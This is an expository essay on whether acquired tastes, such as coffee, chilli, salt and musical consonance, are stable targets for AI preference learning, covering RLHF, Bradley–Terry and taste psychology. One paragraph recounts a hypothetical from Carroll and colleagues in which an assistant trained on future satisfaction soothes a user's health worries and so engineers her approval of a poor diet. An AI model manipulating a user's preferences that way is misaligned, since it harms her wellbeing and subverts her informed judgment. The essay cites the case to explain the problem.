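# Acquired tastes as targets for AI preference learning

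## What preference learning assumes about taste

An acquired taste is a liking that a person lacked at first and gained through exposure, learning or effort. A woman who disliked black coffee at twenty and drinks it every day at thirty has one. The usual examples are foods, but the lexicon entry *Acquired Taste* (2018) adds classical music and jazz, which children seldom enjoy unprompted but adults can learn to enjoy. Acquired tastes matter in practice for artificial intelligence because many AI systems now rely on preference learning, which means inferring what a person wants from choices, ratings or other behaviour so that a system can act on it. Most methods of preference learning assume that a person has one fixed preference to find, but the coffee drinker's preference changed between twenty and thirty.

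Suppose an AI assistant places a woman's coffee order each morning and has a few months of her orders to learn from, all for black coffee. The orders suggest that she likes it, but someone who dislikes the taste and needs the caffeine would leave the same record, as would someone whose office machine makes nothing else. Even if the assistant correctly infers that she likes black coffee, it still has to decide how far to rely on that preference, including whether to expect the same order in five years and whether to keep ordering if she says she wants to cut down. If the assistant had observed her at twenty, before she acquired the taste, it would have learned from equally good evidence never to bring her coffee.

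Pleasure here means the enjoyment a person gets from having or doing something, such as drinking the first mouthful of coffee in the morning. A taste is a disposition to get pleasure from a certain kind of thing, so a coffee drinker has a taste for black coffee even while she is asleep. A preference ranks one option above another. Pleasure is only one possible reason for the ranking, since she may prefer coffee to tea on a working day because it keeps her awake. A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action, and researchers use it to represent what a person values. A preference-learning system infers a reward function from a person's choices. It does not measure pleasure, so it can learn about taste only indirectly.

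### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the inverse problem as finding a reward function that would make the observed behaviour optimal. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) applied the idea to taxi routes in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They collected GPS traces from 25 drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, described each route by 22 counts (such as miles of interstate, miles of local road and number of left turns), and looked for the weights on these counts that made the drivers' actual routes most probable. On trips held back from the fitting, the model's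 most likely route matched the real one for about 79% of its distance, against 72% for a model that predicted the fastest route. For the coffee drinker, the equivalent would be a log of orders, prices and queues, from which a system would infer how much weight she puts on flavour, price and waiting.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets its data by asking people to compare a model's outputs. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of one- or two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a game and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give higher total scores to the clips people picked. A second network, which controlled the robot, learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly, and people then compared clips of the new behaviour. About an hour of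 these judgments was enough to teach a backflip, a task whose reward function is hard to write by hand. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same loop to a language model. The model first learned to imitate answers that people had written. Contractors then ranked its outputs, a reward model learned to predict their rankings, and reinforcement learning tuned the language model to raise the predicted reward. Preference training is now one stage in a longer process, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and RLHF remains the main technique in that stage.

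All of these experiments combined data from many people. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of weights to the whole group of drivers, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that their procedure followed the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their 40 or so contractors and themselves. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that the contractors' answers were personal preferences. They argue that a contractor following instructions about helpfulness or harmlessness assesses how good an answer is of its kind, much as a judge at a dog show does. So a general chatbot's training data contains little evidence about how much anyone likes coffee. Personal taste becomes relevant when a system gathers one user's choices and ratings over months or years, and such a system usually uses the same mathematics.

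### The noisy-choice model

Nobody chooses with perfect consistency, so both methods need a rule that ties reward to choice and leaves room for slips. The usual rule is the noisy-choice model, which the literature also calls Boltzmann rationality. In the simpler of the forms that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) give in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, a person picks option c from a set of options with probability

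P(c) ∝ exp(β · R(c))

where R(c) is the reward of the option and the sign ∝ means "in proportion to". To get actual probabilities one computes exp(βR) for every option and divides each result by the total. The number β describes how reliably the person goes for the higher reward. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability.

Suppose β = 1 and the rewards are 2 for black coffee, 1 for tea and 0 for water. The exponentials of these rewards are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the model predicts coffee on 67% of mornings, tea on 24% and water on 9%. Without water as an option, coffee is still 2.72 times as likely as tea. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this property to an axiom of the psychologist Luce, under which adding or removing other options doesn't change the relative odds of two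 options.

When there are only two options, A and B, the rule becomes the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952:

P(A over B) = exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B)))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(βR(A)) produces the right-hand form. If β = 1 and coffee scores 1 more than tea, exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the probability that she takes coffee is 1/1.37, or 73%. Score differences of 0, 2 and 3 give probabilities of 50%, 88% and 95%. Learning runs the calculation backwards, so if she takes coffee over tea 73 times in 100, a system infers a score difference of about 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this approach as still the most common basis for training reward models.

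The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every drink changes no predictions. Choices between coffee and tea therefore don't show whether a woman loves coffee or only dislikes it less than tea. The formula also multiplies the difference by β, so a mild preference that she acts on carefully (a difference of 0.5 with β = 2) gives the same choice probabilities as a stronger one that she acts on carelessly (a difference of 1 with β = 1). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly treats Bradley–Terry as a local approximation, not as a claim that human values are literally single numbers.

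Christiano and colleagues also found it useful to assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, however obvious the choice. This lowers the 73% to about 71% and caps every prediction at 95%. These random answers favor neither option. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) objects that a single fixed β treats every departure from the reward function as uniform random error, when some departures are systematic. A change in taste produces systematic departures.

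### The static-preference assumption

These formulas don't include the date, so R(coffee) is the same number for the woman at twenty and at thirty. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this the static-preference assumption, meaning that one unchanging reward function describes a person over time. The assumption applies both when the system learns and when it acts. In learning, Christiano and colleagues fit their reward model to all the comparisons collected so far, so old and new choices count as evidence about the same R. Their estimate changes as data come in, but R is assumed to stay fixed. In acting, the system maximises the sum of R over future steps, as though the person would score the last step by the same standard as the first.

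Suppose a woman chooses between coffee and tea 100 times at twenty and takes coffee 10 times. At thirty, having acquired a taste for coffee, she chooses another 100 times and takes it 90 times. With β = 1, the first set of choices implies that coffee scores about 2.2 below tea, and the second that it scores about 2.2 above. In the combined data she takes coffee in 100 of 200 choices, which implies a difference of zero. The reward function fitted to that data describes her as indifferent between the two drinks, although she had a strong preference at both ages.

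Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise the assumption at length, but grant that it is reasonable when a system deals with people over fairly short periods and apart from their wider social setting. The early experiments fit those conditions well enough. The contractors who compared video clips worked for between 30 minutes and 5 hours, too short a time for their idea of a good backflip to change much. The assumption is less reasonable for a person's breakfasts over ten years, because tastes have time to change.

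A deeper defence holds that she always had a taste for coffee and only had to discover it. On that view, only her knowledge of the true R changed, and a system could aim at the underlying preference before she knew she had it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss such methods and add that these methods leave out genuine changes in what a person values. *Acquired Taste* draws a similar distinction between discovering a taste and constructing one. The defence works for someone who tries a mango for the first time and loves it, but less well for someone who knew what coffee tasted like, disliked it, and came to like it after fifty cups. It is hard to say what her hidden liking consisted of at twenty, beyond the fact that she would later like coffee.

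Giving a single formula more inputs, such as the date or the number of cups she has drunk so far, would also improve its predictions. But as Carroll and colleagues point out for their own models, in which the reward function can change, adding the person's state of mind to the inputs does not settle which of the person's evaluations the system should serve when earlier and later ones disagree. Some newer systems drop the assumption that preferences are fixed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that revises its memory of a user as preferences drift, with a changed favourite drink as one of its examples. Such systems are still the exception, if Kanwal and Tran (2026) are right in *Constructive Alignment* that most approaches treat human preferences as fixed targets to infer and optimise.

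### Three meanings of "stable"

Calling a taste a stable target can mean that it persists, that a system can learn it from the person's behaviour, or that the person would endorse it. People easily confuse these meanings because the most familiar tastes fit all three.

Her liking for coffee persists if she still has it next year. A claim that a taste persists has to specify a period, since a taste that lasts a decade may not last a lifetime. When a system uses the noisy-choice model with a single R, the model assumes persistence and provides no way to test it.

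A taste is recoverable if enough observations, together with a correct account of how the person chooses, would identify it. Ng and Russell identified the central difficulty early on, which is that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ziebart and colleagues call recovering a person's exact reward weights an ill-posed problem, and note that even a reward of zero for everything fits, because then every route is equally good. Watching someone drink black coffee on ten thousand more mornings would not show whether she enjoys it or needs the caffeine, but offering her good decaf for a week might.

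An endorsed preference is one that the person would still approve of having after informed reflection. No term in exp(βR) represents this approval, so R(coffee) is the same whether the person is glad she learned to drink coffee or regrets starting.

A taste can pass one of these tests and fail another. If coffee ruins her sleep and she wishes she had never started drinking it, her taste for it may still last for decades and show clearly in her orders, but she does not endorse it. Or she may love coffee and be glad that she does, but drink tea at home because her partner cannot stand the smell of coffee, so a record of her breakfasts would suggest that she prefers tea. A taste may also be welcome but short-lived, like a summer's enthusiasm for one band. *Acquired Taste* considers the complaint that unstable tastes are inauthentic, and allows that a person who really comes to enjoy something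 has a legitimate experience, however briefly it lasts.

What a person endorses can also change. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order fast food. In a second version, training has rewarded the assistant for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health raises satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up content with her diet and with the assistant's part in it, which might have horrified her at the start. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant produced it, which is why the definition requires informed reflection and not only stated approval.

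## How tastes are acquired and how far people differ

A woman who disliked coffee at twenty and loves it at thirty may have acquired the taste in several ways. She may simply have drunk a lot of it. The caffeine may have woken her up so often that the flavour became welcome, or she may have drunk it with cake, or among friends who liked it. She may have come to enjoy the bitterness that first put her off. These routes usually overlap in ordinary life, so experimenters have tried to separate them. The route matters for preference learning because on some routes she discovers a pleasure she could have had at twenty, while on others the pleasure did not exist until she had drunk the coffee.

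### Repeated exposure

The simplest way to acquire a taste is to try the same food repeatedly, and much of the evidence for this comes from studies of small children eating vegetables. In *The Lasting Influences of Early Food-Related Variety Experience*, Maier-Nöth, Schaal and colleagues (2016) followed up 89 infants from Aalen in Germany and Dijon in France. Each infant disliked one vegetable so much that its mother had decided not to offer it again. At about seven months old, the infants got this vegetable and a well-liked one on alternate days for 16 days. By the eighth serving, more than 80% of them ate and liked the two about equally. At 15 months, 79% of the children still liked the vegetable they had once disliked, as did 73% at three years and 57% at six. Mothers supplied the figures for the first two ages through questionnaires, and about half of the families in the wider study had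 dropped out by the time the children were six. Some of the researchers worked for Nestlé, which sells baby food.

Every infant in that part of the study got the disliked vegetable, so some of them might have grown out of the dislike anyway. A randomised trial called Tiny Tastes, described in *Eating Veggies Is Fun!*, addressed this by including children who got no tastings. Children aged four to six rated six vegetables by pointing to faces that meant yummy, just okay or yucky, and each child's fourth-ranked vegetable became the target. Three groups then tasted a small piece of their target in 12 sessions over three weeks. One group got stickers for tasting, another got praise, and the third got neither. All three groups, including the one with no reward, came to like the target more than the unexposed children did, with no significant difference between the three, and the gain was still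 there three months later.

Exposure doesn't work for every food. *A Systematic Review of Methods for Increasing Vegetable Consumption in Early Childhood* covers seven studies that used between 7 and 14 exposures, and six of them found good evidence for the method. In the seventh, exposure worked for cauliflower but not for Brussels sprouts, and the researchers suspected that exposure is too weak for very bitter vegetables. Children may also eat more of a food without liking it more. *To Taste or Not to Taste* reports on a preschool programme that got children to eat more jicama, a crisp root vegetable. The share who called it yummy rose from 55% to 77% over two years, but it also rose from 39% to 51% in the comparison group, and the difference in liking between the groups was not significant. A system that recorded only what the children ate would have reported a change in taste that their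 ratings do not clearly confirm.

### Caffeine, calories and other pairings

People can also come to like a flavour because of how the food or drink affects them after they swallow it. Smit and Blackburn (2005) had people taste identically flavoured drinks several times, some with caffeine and theobromine (the active compounds in chocolate) and some with a placebo. People developed a strong preference for the drink with the compounds. Since the flavour was the same, the preference must have come from the compounds' effects on body and mind.

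Once such a taste exists, it can be a taste for the flavour itself. In 1994, Paul Rozin, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and a colleague tested what satisfies a craving for chocolate. *Chili pepper and reversal of innate aversions* reports that milk chocolate reduced the craving by 62 points on a 100-point scale. White chocolate, which lacks the active compounds, reduced it by 42. Capsules of cocoa, which contain them, reduced it by only 16, about as much as capsules of starch (19) or nothing (12). Adding a cocoa capsule to white chocolate raised the reduction from 42 to 43. Similarly, a woman who first liked coffee for the caffeine might now enjoy decaf.

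Calories could work in the same way as caffeine, if the body learns that a flavour comes with energy. But added calories seem unnecessary for getting children to eat a new vegetable. According to Maier-Nöth and colleagues, in experiments with infants and young children, repeated exposure raised intake of a new vegetable whether or not the researchers had added energy or a familiar taste the children liked. The effect lasted up to six months.

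Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much people like something after it has repeatedly appeared with something they already like or dislike. For example, someone who likes cake might come to like coffee more if the two are always served together. The classic meta-analysis is *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010). *When conflict influences liking* gives the meta-analysis's main result as an average effect of d = 0.52 across 214 studies, where d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of 0.52 means that about 70% of the ratings in one condition lie above the average of the other. Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) cite an experiment in which the effect grew with the number of pairings and levelled off after about 20.

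*Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* (2007) describes an experiment with drinks in which one flavour always came with sugar and another always with a bitter additive. When people later tasted both flavours, only those who had noticed the pairings preferred the one that had come with sugar. This suggests that they had formed a belief about the flavours rather than simply picking up a feeling without noticing.

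The role of conditioning in tastes outside the laboratory is less clear. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025), a meta-analysis of attempts to change attitudes and behaviour through conditioning, concludes that it is only minimally efficient, and finds weaker effects when researchers wait before measuring. *Evaluative Conditioning* (2023), a review of the field, lists its relevance to everyday life among the most important open questions. An average laboratory effect of half a standard deviation is therefore poor evidence that pairing coffee with cake could make someone who hates coffee love it.

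### Other people, and learning to like a burn

People mostly encounter other people's example together with the food itself, so the effect of example is hard to study separately. WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015) reports Rozin's explanation that whether people enjoy chilli or can't stand it probably depends on how far others have pressed or taught them to eat it. His evidence comes from a study in which he and Deborah Schiller asked chilli eaters in Mexico and the United States how they had started. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* reports that 46% of the Americans who liked chilli said their parents had given it to them early at home, compared with 6% of those who did not like it. Of the Mexican mothers, 77% believed that there was pressure from a friend or sibling to eat it.

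Those are memories, and people who like chilli may remember more of it at home than there was. Parents also pass on their genes, which could affect how the food tastes. Tiny Tastes is a better test of one social influence, because the researchers chose at random which children to praise. Praise made no detectable difference when the children were already tasting the vegetable. Company may therefore matter mainly because it gets people to take the first ten bites, although praise from a researcher is a poor substitute for watching an admired older brother eat.

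Chilli is the best-known case of people coming to enjoy a sensation that was unpleasant at first. Rozin and Schiller (1980), in *The nature and acquisition of a preference for chili pepper by humans*, combined interviews, observation and tasting tests. According to *Spicy Personality*, the main participants were 57 students and Hispanic Americans in the United States and 63 people from a Mexican village, and another 265 Mexican children did a short preference test. The adults tried foods with rising amounts of capsaicin, the chemical that makes chilli burn, so the researchers could find the levels at which each person noticed it, liked it best and could no longer stand it. The Mexicans ate chilli about three times a day and the Americans a few times a week, but most people in both groups liked it. In Mexican homes, the researchers watched children gradually get used to the heat.

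Rozin and Schiller found that people who like chilli still feel the irritation, and that they like the same burning that puts other people off. Gradually increasing exposure seemed to be enough to produce this liking. The study did not establish why. People might come to like the burn because it makes food livelier, because of effects after eating or because of social rewards. Or the initial unpleasantness might be essential, because people enjoy an alarm from the body that they know to be false, as they do on a roller coaster. Rozin later called this benign masochism. Among people who gave chilli more than 40 points out of 100, he found that 43% agreed that their favourite level of burn was about the highest they could stand before it became too painful. For roller coasters, 60% agreed with the equivalent statement. These answers fit benign masochism, but more than half of the chilli likers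 did not agree that they prefer a burn close to their limit.

### A learning rule and two accounts

A simple rule shows how a person's expectations can follow her experience. Let V be how good she expects coffee to be, and r how good the next cup turns out to be. After drinking it she revises her expectation:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The arrow means that the value on the right replaces the old V. The difference r − V is the surprise, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that is added to V. Suppose she expects −2, each cup gives her 3, and α = 0.3. The first cup is better than expected by 5, so V rises by 1.5 to −0.5. The second is better by 3.5, which raises V to 0.55, and the third raises it to 1.29. Each cup closes 30% of the remaining gap, so the gains shrink, and after ten cups V is about 2.86. The levelling off after 20 pairings in conditioning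 experiments has roughly this shape.

People have to choose a drink before tasting it, so they go by what they expect. If tea is worth 1 to her and she follows the noisy-choice model with β = 1, she picks coffee over tea with a probability of about 5% before her first cup and 57% after her third. A system that reads her reward directly from her choices would infer that she had come to like coffee more, although every cup gave her the same pleasure.

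This is the discovery account of acquired taste, in which the pleasure was available all along and the target stays fixed at r = 3 while her choices change. A system aiming at this target would have a reason to suggest a free sample, because someone who expects −2 and can have tea instead may never order the cup that would correct her expectation.

On the change account, r itself changes. Suppose the first cup is as bad as she expects, at −2, and each cup is better than the last by 1, so the sixth gives her 3. With the same learning rate, her expectation rises from −2 to about 1.06 after the sixth cup, and the probability that she chooses coffee over tea rises from 5% to 51%. Someone who saw only her orders would find it hard to tell the two accounts apart. But on this account no single number describes what coffee is worth to her, because its worth rises from −2 to 3.

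On the change account, her tastes might still follow a fixed rule, such as each cup adding 1 to her pleasure up to a limit of 3. Knowing the rule would help a system predict her tastes but, as with the models of Carroll and colleagues, would not settle whether she should drink the bad cups to reach the good ones.

We can distinguish the accounts by asking people how much they enjoy something each time they taste it, starting with the first. If they are discovering a pleasure, their first rating should already be high, and only their expectations and choices should change afterward. If the pleasure is changing, their ratings should rise. Researchers measured infants' intake and liking at every meal in Aalen and Dijon, and both rose for the disliked vegetable, which fits the account that the pleasure changes.

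A defender of discovery could answer that babies are wary of anything new, and that this wariness hid a pleasure that was there from the first spoonful. *How Infants and Young Children Learn About Food* offers slight support for this. In the German group, infants whose mothers were wary of new foods increased their intake of the disliked vegetable faster. If those infants had inherited or copied the wariness, they had more of it to lose. But the mothers' answers are only indirect evidence of what the infants felt.

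Chilli is harder to explain as discovery. *Chili pepper preference development and its impact on dietary intake* reports an experiment in which Stevenson and Yeomans repeatedly served people the same spicy meal. People liked it more the fifth time than the first, although their ratings went up and down in between. The increase did not depend on whether the burn was unfamiliar at the start, so fading wariness is an unlikely cause. Nor did it depend on changes in how strong the burn felt, which agrees with Rozin and Schiller's finding that chilli lovers are not numb. The sensation seems to stay much the same while the pleasure in it changes. The increase in liking did not carry over to the burn in tomato juice.

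The experiment with sugared and bitter flavours seems to favour the discovery account, because only people who knew about the pairing changed their ratings. They had learned a fact about the flavours, much as someone might learn that a café is good. However, beliefs can also alter the pleasure itself. The psychologist Paul Bloom argues in *Why We Like What We Like* that enjoyment depends on what people think a thing really is. For example, people enjoy a painting more or less depending on who they think painted it, and a tape measure sold for about $50,000 because it had belonged to John F. Kennedy. If he is right, a higher V can raise r. A woman who has learned to expect good things from coffee may then enjoy the same cup more, which makes the two accounts harder to distinguish.

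### Musical consonance among the Tsimane'

Most Western listeners find some combinations of notes pleasant, or consonant, such as the octave and the fifth, and others unpleasant, or dissonant, such as two neighbouring notes on a scale. The Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon, have had little contact with Western music and traditionally do not perform music in groups, so they seldom hear notes sounded together in harmony. McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016), in *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, found that Tsimane' listeners rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, while people in Bolivian towns and cities preferred the consonant ones.

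*Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians* (McPherson, Dolan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the Tsimane' can hear the difference between consonant and dissonant notes. In the study, 31 Tsimane' and 28 non-musicians from the Boston area heard two notes at once and judged whether they were hearing one sound or two. Both groups mistook consonant pairs for a single sound more often than dissonant pairs, so both could hear at least part of what distinguishes consonance from dissonance. They also rated how pleasant the pairs were. The Boston listeners' preference for consonance was large with synthetic notes (d = 1.21) and moderate with sung notes (d = 0.65). Among the Tsimane' the corresponding figures were 0.10 and 0.02, too small to distinguish from no preference.

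The Tsimane' understood the rating task, since they preferred laughs to gasps. They also disliked roughness, the rapid beating that two close frequencies produce, at least as clearly as the Boston listeners did (d = 1.47 against 0.75). They could hear the structure that Westerners enjoy but did not find it pleasant, which is a problem for a simple discovery account of consonance. However, nobody followed them over years of listening to Western harmony to see whether they would come to enjoy it.

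Comparisons elsewhere have found less extreme differences. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that Japanese listeners judge consonance much as Westerners do, while Indian listeners judge it rather differently. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* notes that other researchers have questioned how far the 2016 result generalises, and adds that preferences can vary with culture and still have a shared biological basis. The Tsimane' results show that a preference which feels natural to most Westerners is not universal, but they are weaker evidence of how common such cases are.

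### Smells in nine cultures

Culture seems to matter much less for smells. In *The perception of odor pleasantness is shared across cultures*, Arshamian, Gerkin and colleagues (2022) asked 225 people from nine cultures to rank ten smells from most to least pleasant. The participants included hunter-gatherers in Malaysia and Thailand, farmers in the Andes and city dwellers in Mexico. Each smell was a single kind of molecule. The researchers then divided the variance, or spread, of the ranks among three sources.

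| Source of variance | Share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Molecule | 41% | Some smells rank higher than others among people in general |
| Culture | 6% | A culture's members rank particular smells higher or lower than other people do |
| Individual | 54% | Everything left over, including personal taste and random noise |

The shares add up to 101% because of rounding. To check that the method could detect an effect of culture, the researchers shuffled the smells' labels the same way for everyone in a culture but differently for each culture. Culture then accounted for 41%. When they instead assigned people to cultures at random, so that culture could have no real effect, it still accounted for 2%, which is not much less than the 6% in the original data.

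Comparing pairs of people gives a similar result. On a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, the average agreement between two people's rankings was 0.32 if they came from the same culture and 0.28 if they came from different ones. This means two people from the same culture would order about 66% of pairs of smells the same way, compared with about 64% for two people from different cultures. Knowing where someone lives would hardly help a system predict which smells they like.

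The 54% for individuals is harder to interpret because people who rank the same ten smells twice will not always give the same order. With only one ranking from each person, the 54% includes that noise as well as real differences in taste, so it does not show that more than half of what people like in smells is personal. The 41% for molecules is not necessarily innate either, since shared preferences can be learned. Arshamian and colleagues point out that people everywhere may have had similar experiences, and that even a fetus is exposed to the chemicals of its surroundings.

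*Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, a larger study, supports the same conclusion. It tested 909 people in 16 regions on 12 aspects of smell, including pleasantness, intensity and whether the smell seemed edible. Region explained 8 to 10% of the variance, age about 1% or less, and gender 0.3%. People in different regions differed more on how strong a smell was than on how pleasant it was.

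Both studies are about smells, however, and a smell is only part of a food. Fermented herring is a delicacy in Sweden, but others have called its smell the most repulsive in the world. Diet seems to matter for tastes too. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* cites work with the Hadza, who preferred tastes common in their own diet. People might agree fairly well on the smells of ten isolated molecules and still disagree about which foods they like.

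### Bloom's case for shared pleasures

Bloom thinks the variety in human tastes is easy to exaggerate. In his view, most pleasures arise early in development and all humans share them, and the differences are variations on common themes. He suggests that people start life with a fixed list of pleasures and cannot add to it. Hot fudge sundaes are a modern invention, but they appeal to an old love of sugar and fat. New kinds of music appear all the time, but a creature with no feeling for rhythm would hear all of it as noise. Bloom grants that culture shapes how people enjoy food, sex and art, but he denies that a society could teach its members to enjoy listening to static.

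The smell studies mostly support him. Strangers from different continents agree about smells almost as often as neighbours do, and the same few molecules rank near the top or bottom. Some of the evidence on music also supports him. The Tsimane' also dislike roughness, and *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences* describes experiments in which Western infants looked longer when they heard consonant sounds, which some researchers take as an early preference. But the same article describes a preference that develops with exposure to a culture, and the infants may have looked longer only because consonant sounds were easier to process.

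The Tsimane' indifference to consonance counts against a strong version of the claim. Bloom could reply that all peoples enjoy music and that the preference for consonance is one of the things that vary. He could give a similar reply about chilli, which at first looks like the worst case for him because people come to enjoy something they were born to dislike. If people enjoy chilli as a harmless scare, as Rozin suggests, then it is a variation on an older pleasure, as roller coasters are.

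These replies are plausible, but they defend the list by broadening its entries. If entries are as broad as "harmless scares", almost any new taste will fit one of them, and it is hard to say what discovery would prove Bloom wrong. Broad entries are also of limited use for predicting choices. Two sisters may both enjoy harmless scares, but one gets them from horror films and orders the mildest curry on the menu, while the other has learned to want her curry as hot as she can bear. Even if their basic pleasures have been the same since infancy, a system that orders their dinner needs to know what each has since learned to enjoy.

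## How tastes fade and when wanting outlasts liking

People lose tastes by several processes, which differ in how fast they act and in whether the old liking comes back. A woman who loves black coffee may turn down a third cup in the morning because she has had enough. She may also go off coffee for years because she once drank it an hour before a stomach bug made her sick. An assistant that logs her orders would record no order in either case, although in the first she will want coffee again by the afternoon.

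### Five ways to go off coffee

| Process | What happens to the coffee drinker | How fast it acts | Does the old liking return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiation | The third cup of the morning pleases her less than the first | Minutes | Yes, within hours |
| Habituation | The same coffee every day gives her less and less pleasure | Days to weeks | Usually, after a break or a change |
| Extinction | She switches to decaf, so the flavour no longer brings caffeine | Many cups | Often, and quickly if the caffeine comes back |
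| Counterconditioning | Coffee starts to give her heartburn | Several cups | Sometimes, if the heartburn stops |
| Conditioned aversion | She is violently sick after drinking it | One cup | Sometimes only after years |

Satiation wears off by itself, and it mostly affects the thing a person has just had, which is why someone too full for more stew can still enjoy pudding. A system with data only from a coffee drinker's late mornings, when she has already had some, would underestimate how much she likes coffee, but a few whole days of data would correct the mistake. Habituation runs over weeks, so it looks more like a change of taste. The simplest way to tell the two apart is a break. If a fortnight without coffee restores her pleasure in it, she had habituated and still had the taste.

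Extinction is the fading of a learned response when the reward that used to follow a cue no longer comes. A dog that has learned to salivate at a bell will stop when the bell no longer brings food. But the response often returns after a rest or when the dog hears the bell in a different room, and many psychologists conclude that extinction adds new learning without erasing the old. Rozin's experiment with white chocolate and cocoa capsules suggests that likings can also outlast the reward that created them.

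Counterconditioning replaces the old reward with something unpleasant, and the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V) shows why this should work faster than removing the reward. Suppose she now expects 3 from a cup of coffee, tea is still worth 1, and each cup closes 30% of the gap between what she expects and what she gets. If coffee becomes neutral (r = 0), her expectation falls to 2.1, 1.47, 1.03 and 0.72, so tea overtakes coffee after the fourth cup. If coffee gives her heartburn and r = −3, her expectation falls to 1.2 and then −0.06, so tea overtakes it after the second. But the rule tracks only one value for coffee, so it can't explain why an old liking would come back after a rest. People and animals seem to retain both the old association and the new one. A system that tracks taste with a single estimate will therefore tend to miss a lapsed coffee drinker's return to coffee.

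Conditioned aversion is the fastest of these processes. In the 1950s the psychologist John Garcia gave rats sweetened water and then made some of them ill with radiation. Those rats later drank much less sweetened water than the others. One pairing of taste and illness can be enough, even when the illness comes hours later, whereas most conditioning takes many pairings close together in time. Rats that became nauseous after drinking learned to avoid the taste but not the lights and sounds that had accompanied it.

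Knowing that a food didn't cause an illness does not prevent an aversion to it. Someone who catches a stomach virus on the evening she first eats sushi may find sushi revolting afterwards, even if she knows the fish was fine. The aversion is weaker, or doesn't form at all, if the taste was already familiar before the illness. A person who has drunk coffee daily for ten years is therefore less likely to lose the taste for it after one night of illness than someone who has only had three cups in her life.

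### Salt preferences move, but the liking for sweetness resists

Adults can change how salty they like their food within a few months. In *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982), young adults kept to a low-sodium diet for five months while a comparison group ate as much salt as they liked. After about two months, the dieters began to prefer less salt in soup and crackers, while the comparison group's preferences didn't change. The crackers also came to taste saltier to the dieters.

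The change can be large. *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986) describes a year-long experiment in which people salted their own cream soup. They brought it to 0.72% salt at the start of a low-sodium diet and to 0.33% by week 24. They also rated very salty soup lower than before and mildly salted soup higher. A cooking assistant that had learned one of these people's preferences at the start of the diet, and had not updated it since, would by week 24 be adding more than twice as much salt as the person wanted.

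According to the review *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes*, people start to prefer less salt after eight days of less salty food, but a lasting change takes 4 to 12 weeks. *The Influence of Taste Liking* reports that people who eat more salt come to prefer more of it. The same review notes that the dieters in the long trials cut their sodium by more than a fifth, and that smaller cuts may not have the same effect.

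People's tastes can change without their trying to change them. *Effect of Salt Reduction on Consumer Acceptance and Sensory Quality of Food* describes a four-week study in which researchers gradually halved the salt in the bread at a breakfast buffet, and people did not eat less bread. In *Failure to compensate decreased dietary sodium with increased table salt usage* (1987), eleven students ate all their meals at a research centre without knowing that their saltshakers were being weighed. When the researchers cut the sodium in the food by about half, the students replaced less than 20% of the missing amount from the shaker. If they had been aiming for a fixed level of saltiness, they would probably have replaced more, although they may have needed less because salt sprinkled on the surface of food tastes stronger than salt cooked into it.

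*Reducing Sodium in Foods* calls the evidence on salt inconclusive and cites studies that found no such shift. It also reports the view that the preference changes because people taste less salt, not because of the amount of sodium in the body.

Many health agencies assume that sweetness works the same way, so that people who eat fewer sweet things will come to like sweetness less. *The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 180 healthy adults in the Netherlands. For six months, the researchers supplied about half of each person's food. They randomly assigned participants to three groups, for which sweet products made up 7%, 35% or 80% of the supplies. They told participants that the study was about the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its real purpose. Six times over ten months, participants tasted lemonades, custards and cakes, each at five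 levels of sweetness, and rated how much they liked them.

The three diets had no detectable effect on how much people liked any level of sweetness or on how sweet the samples tasted to them. *Effects of Non-Nutritive Sweeteners and Sweet Taste Exposure on Weight Management* also reports no effect on the share of sweet food people chose at test breakfasts. Four months after the supplies stopped, the groups no longer differed in how much sweet food they ate. A system that learned from their food diaries during those six months would have inferred that the groups had different tastes, even though their tastes were similar.

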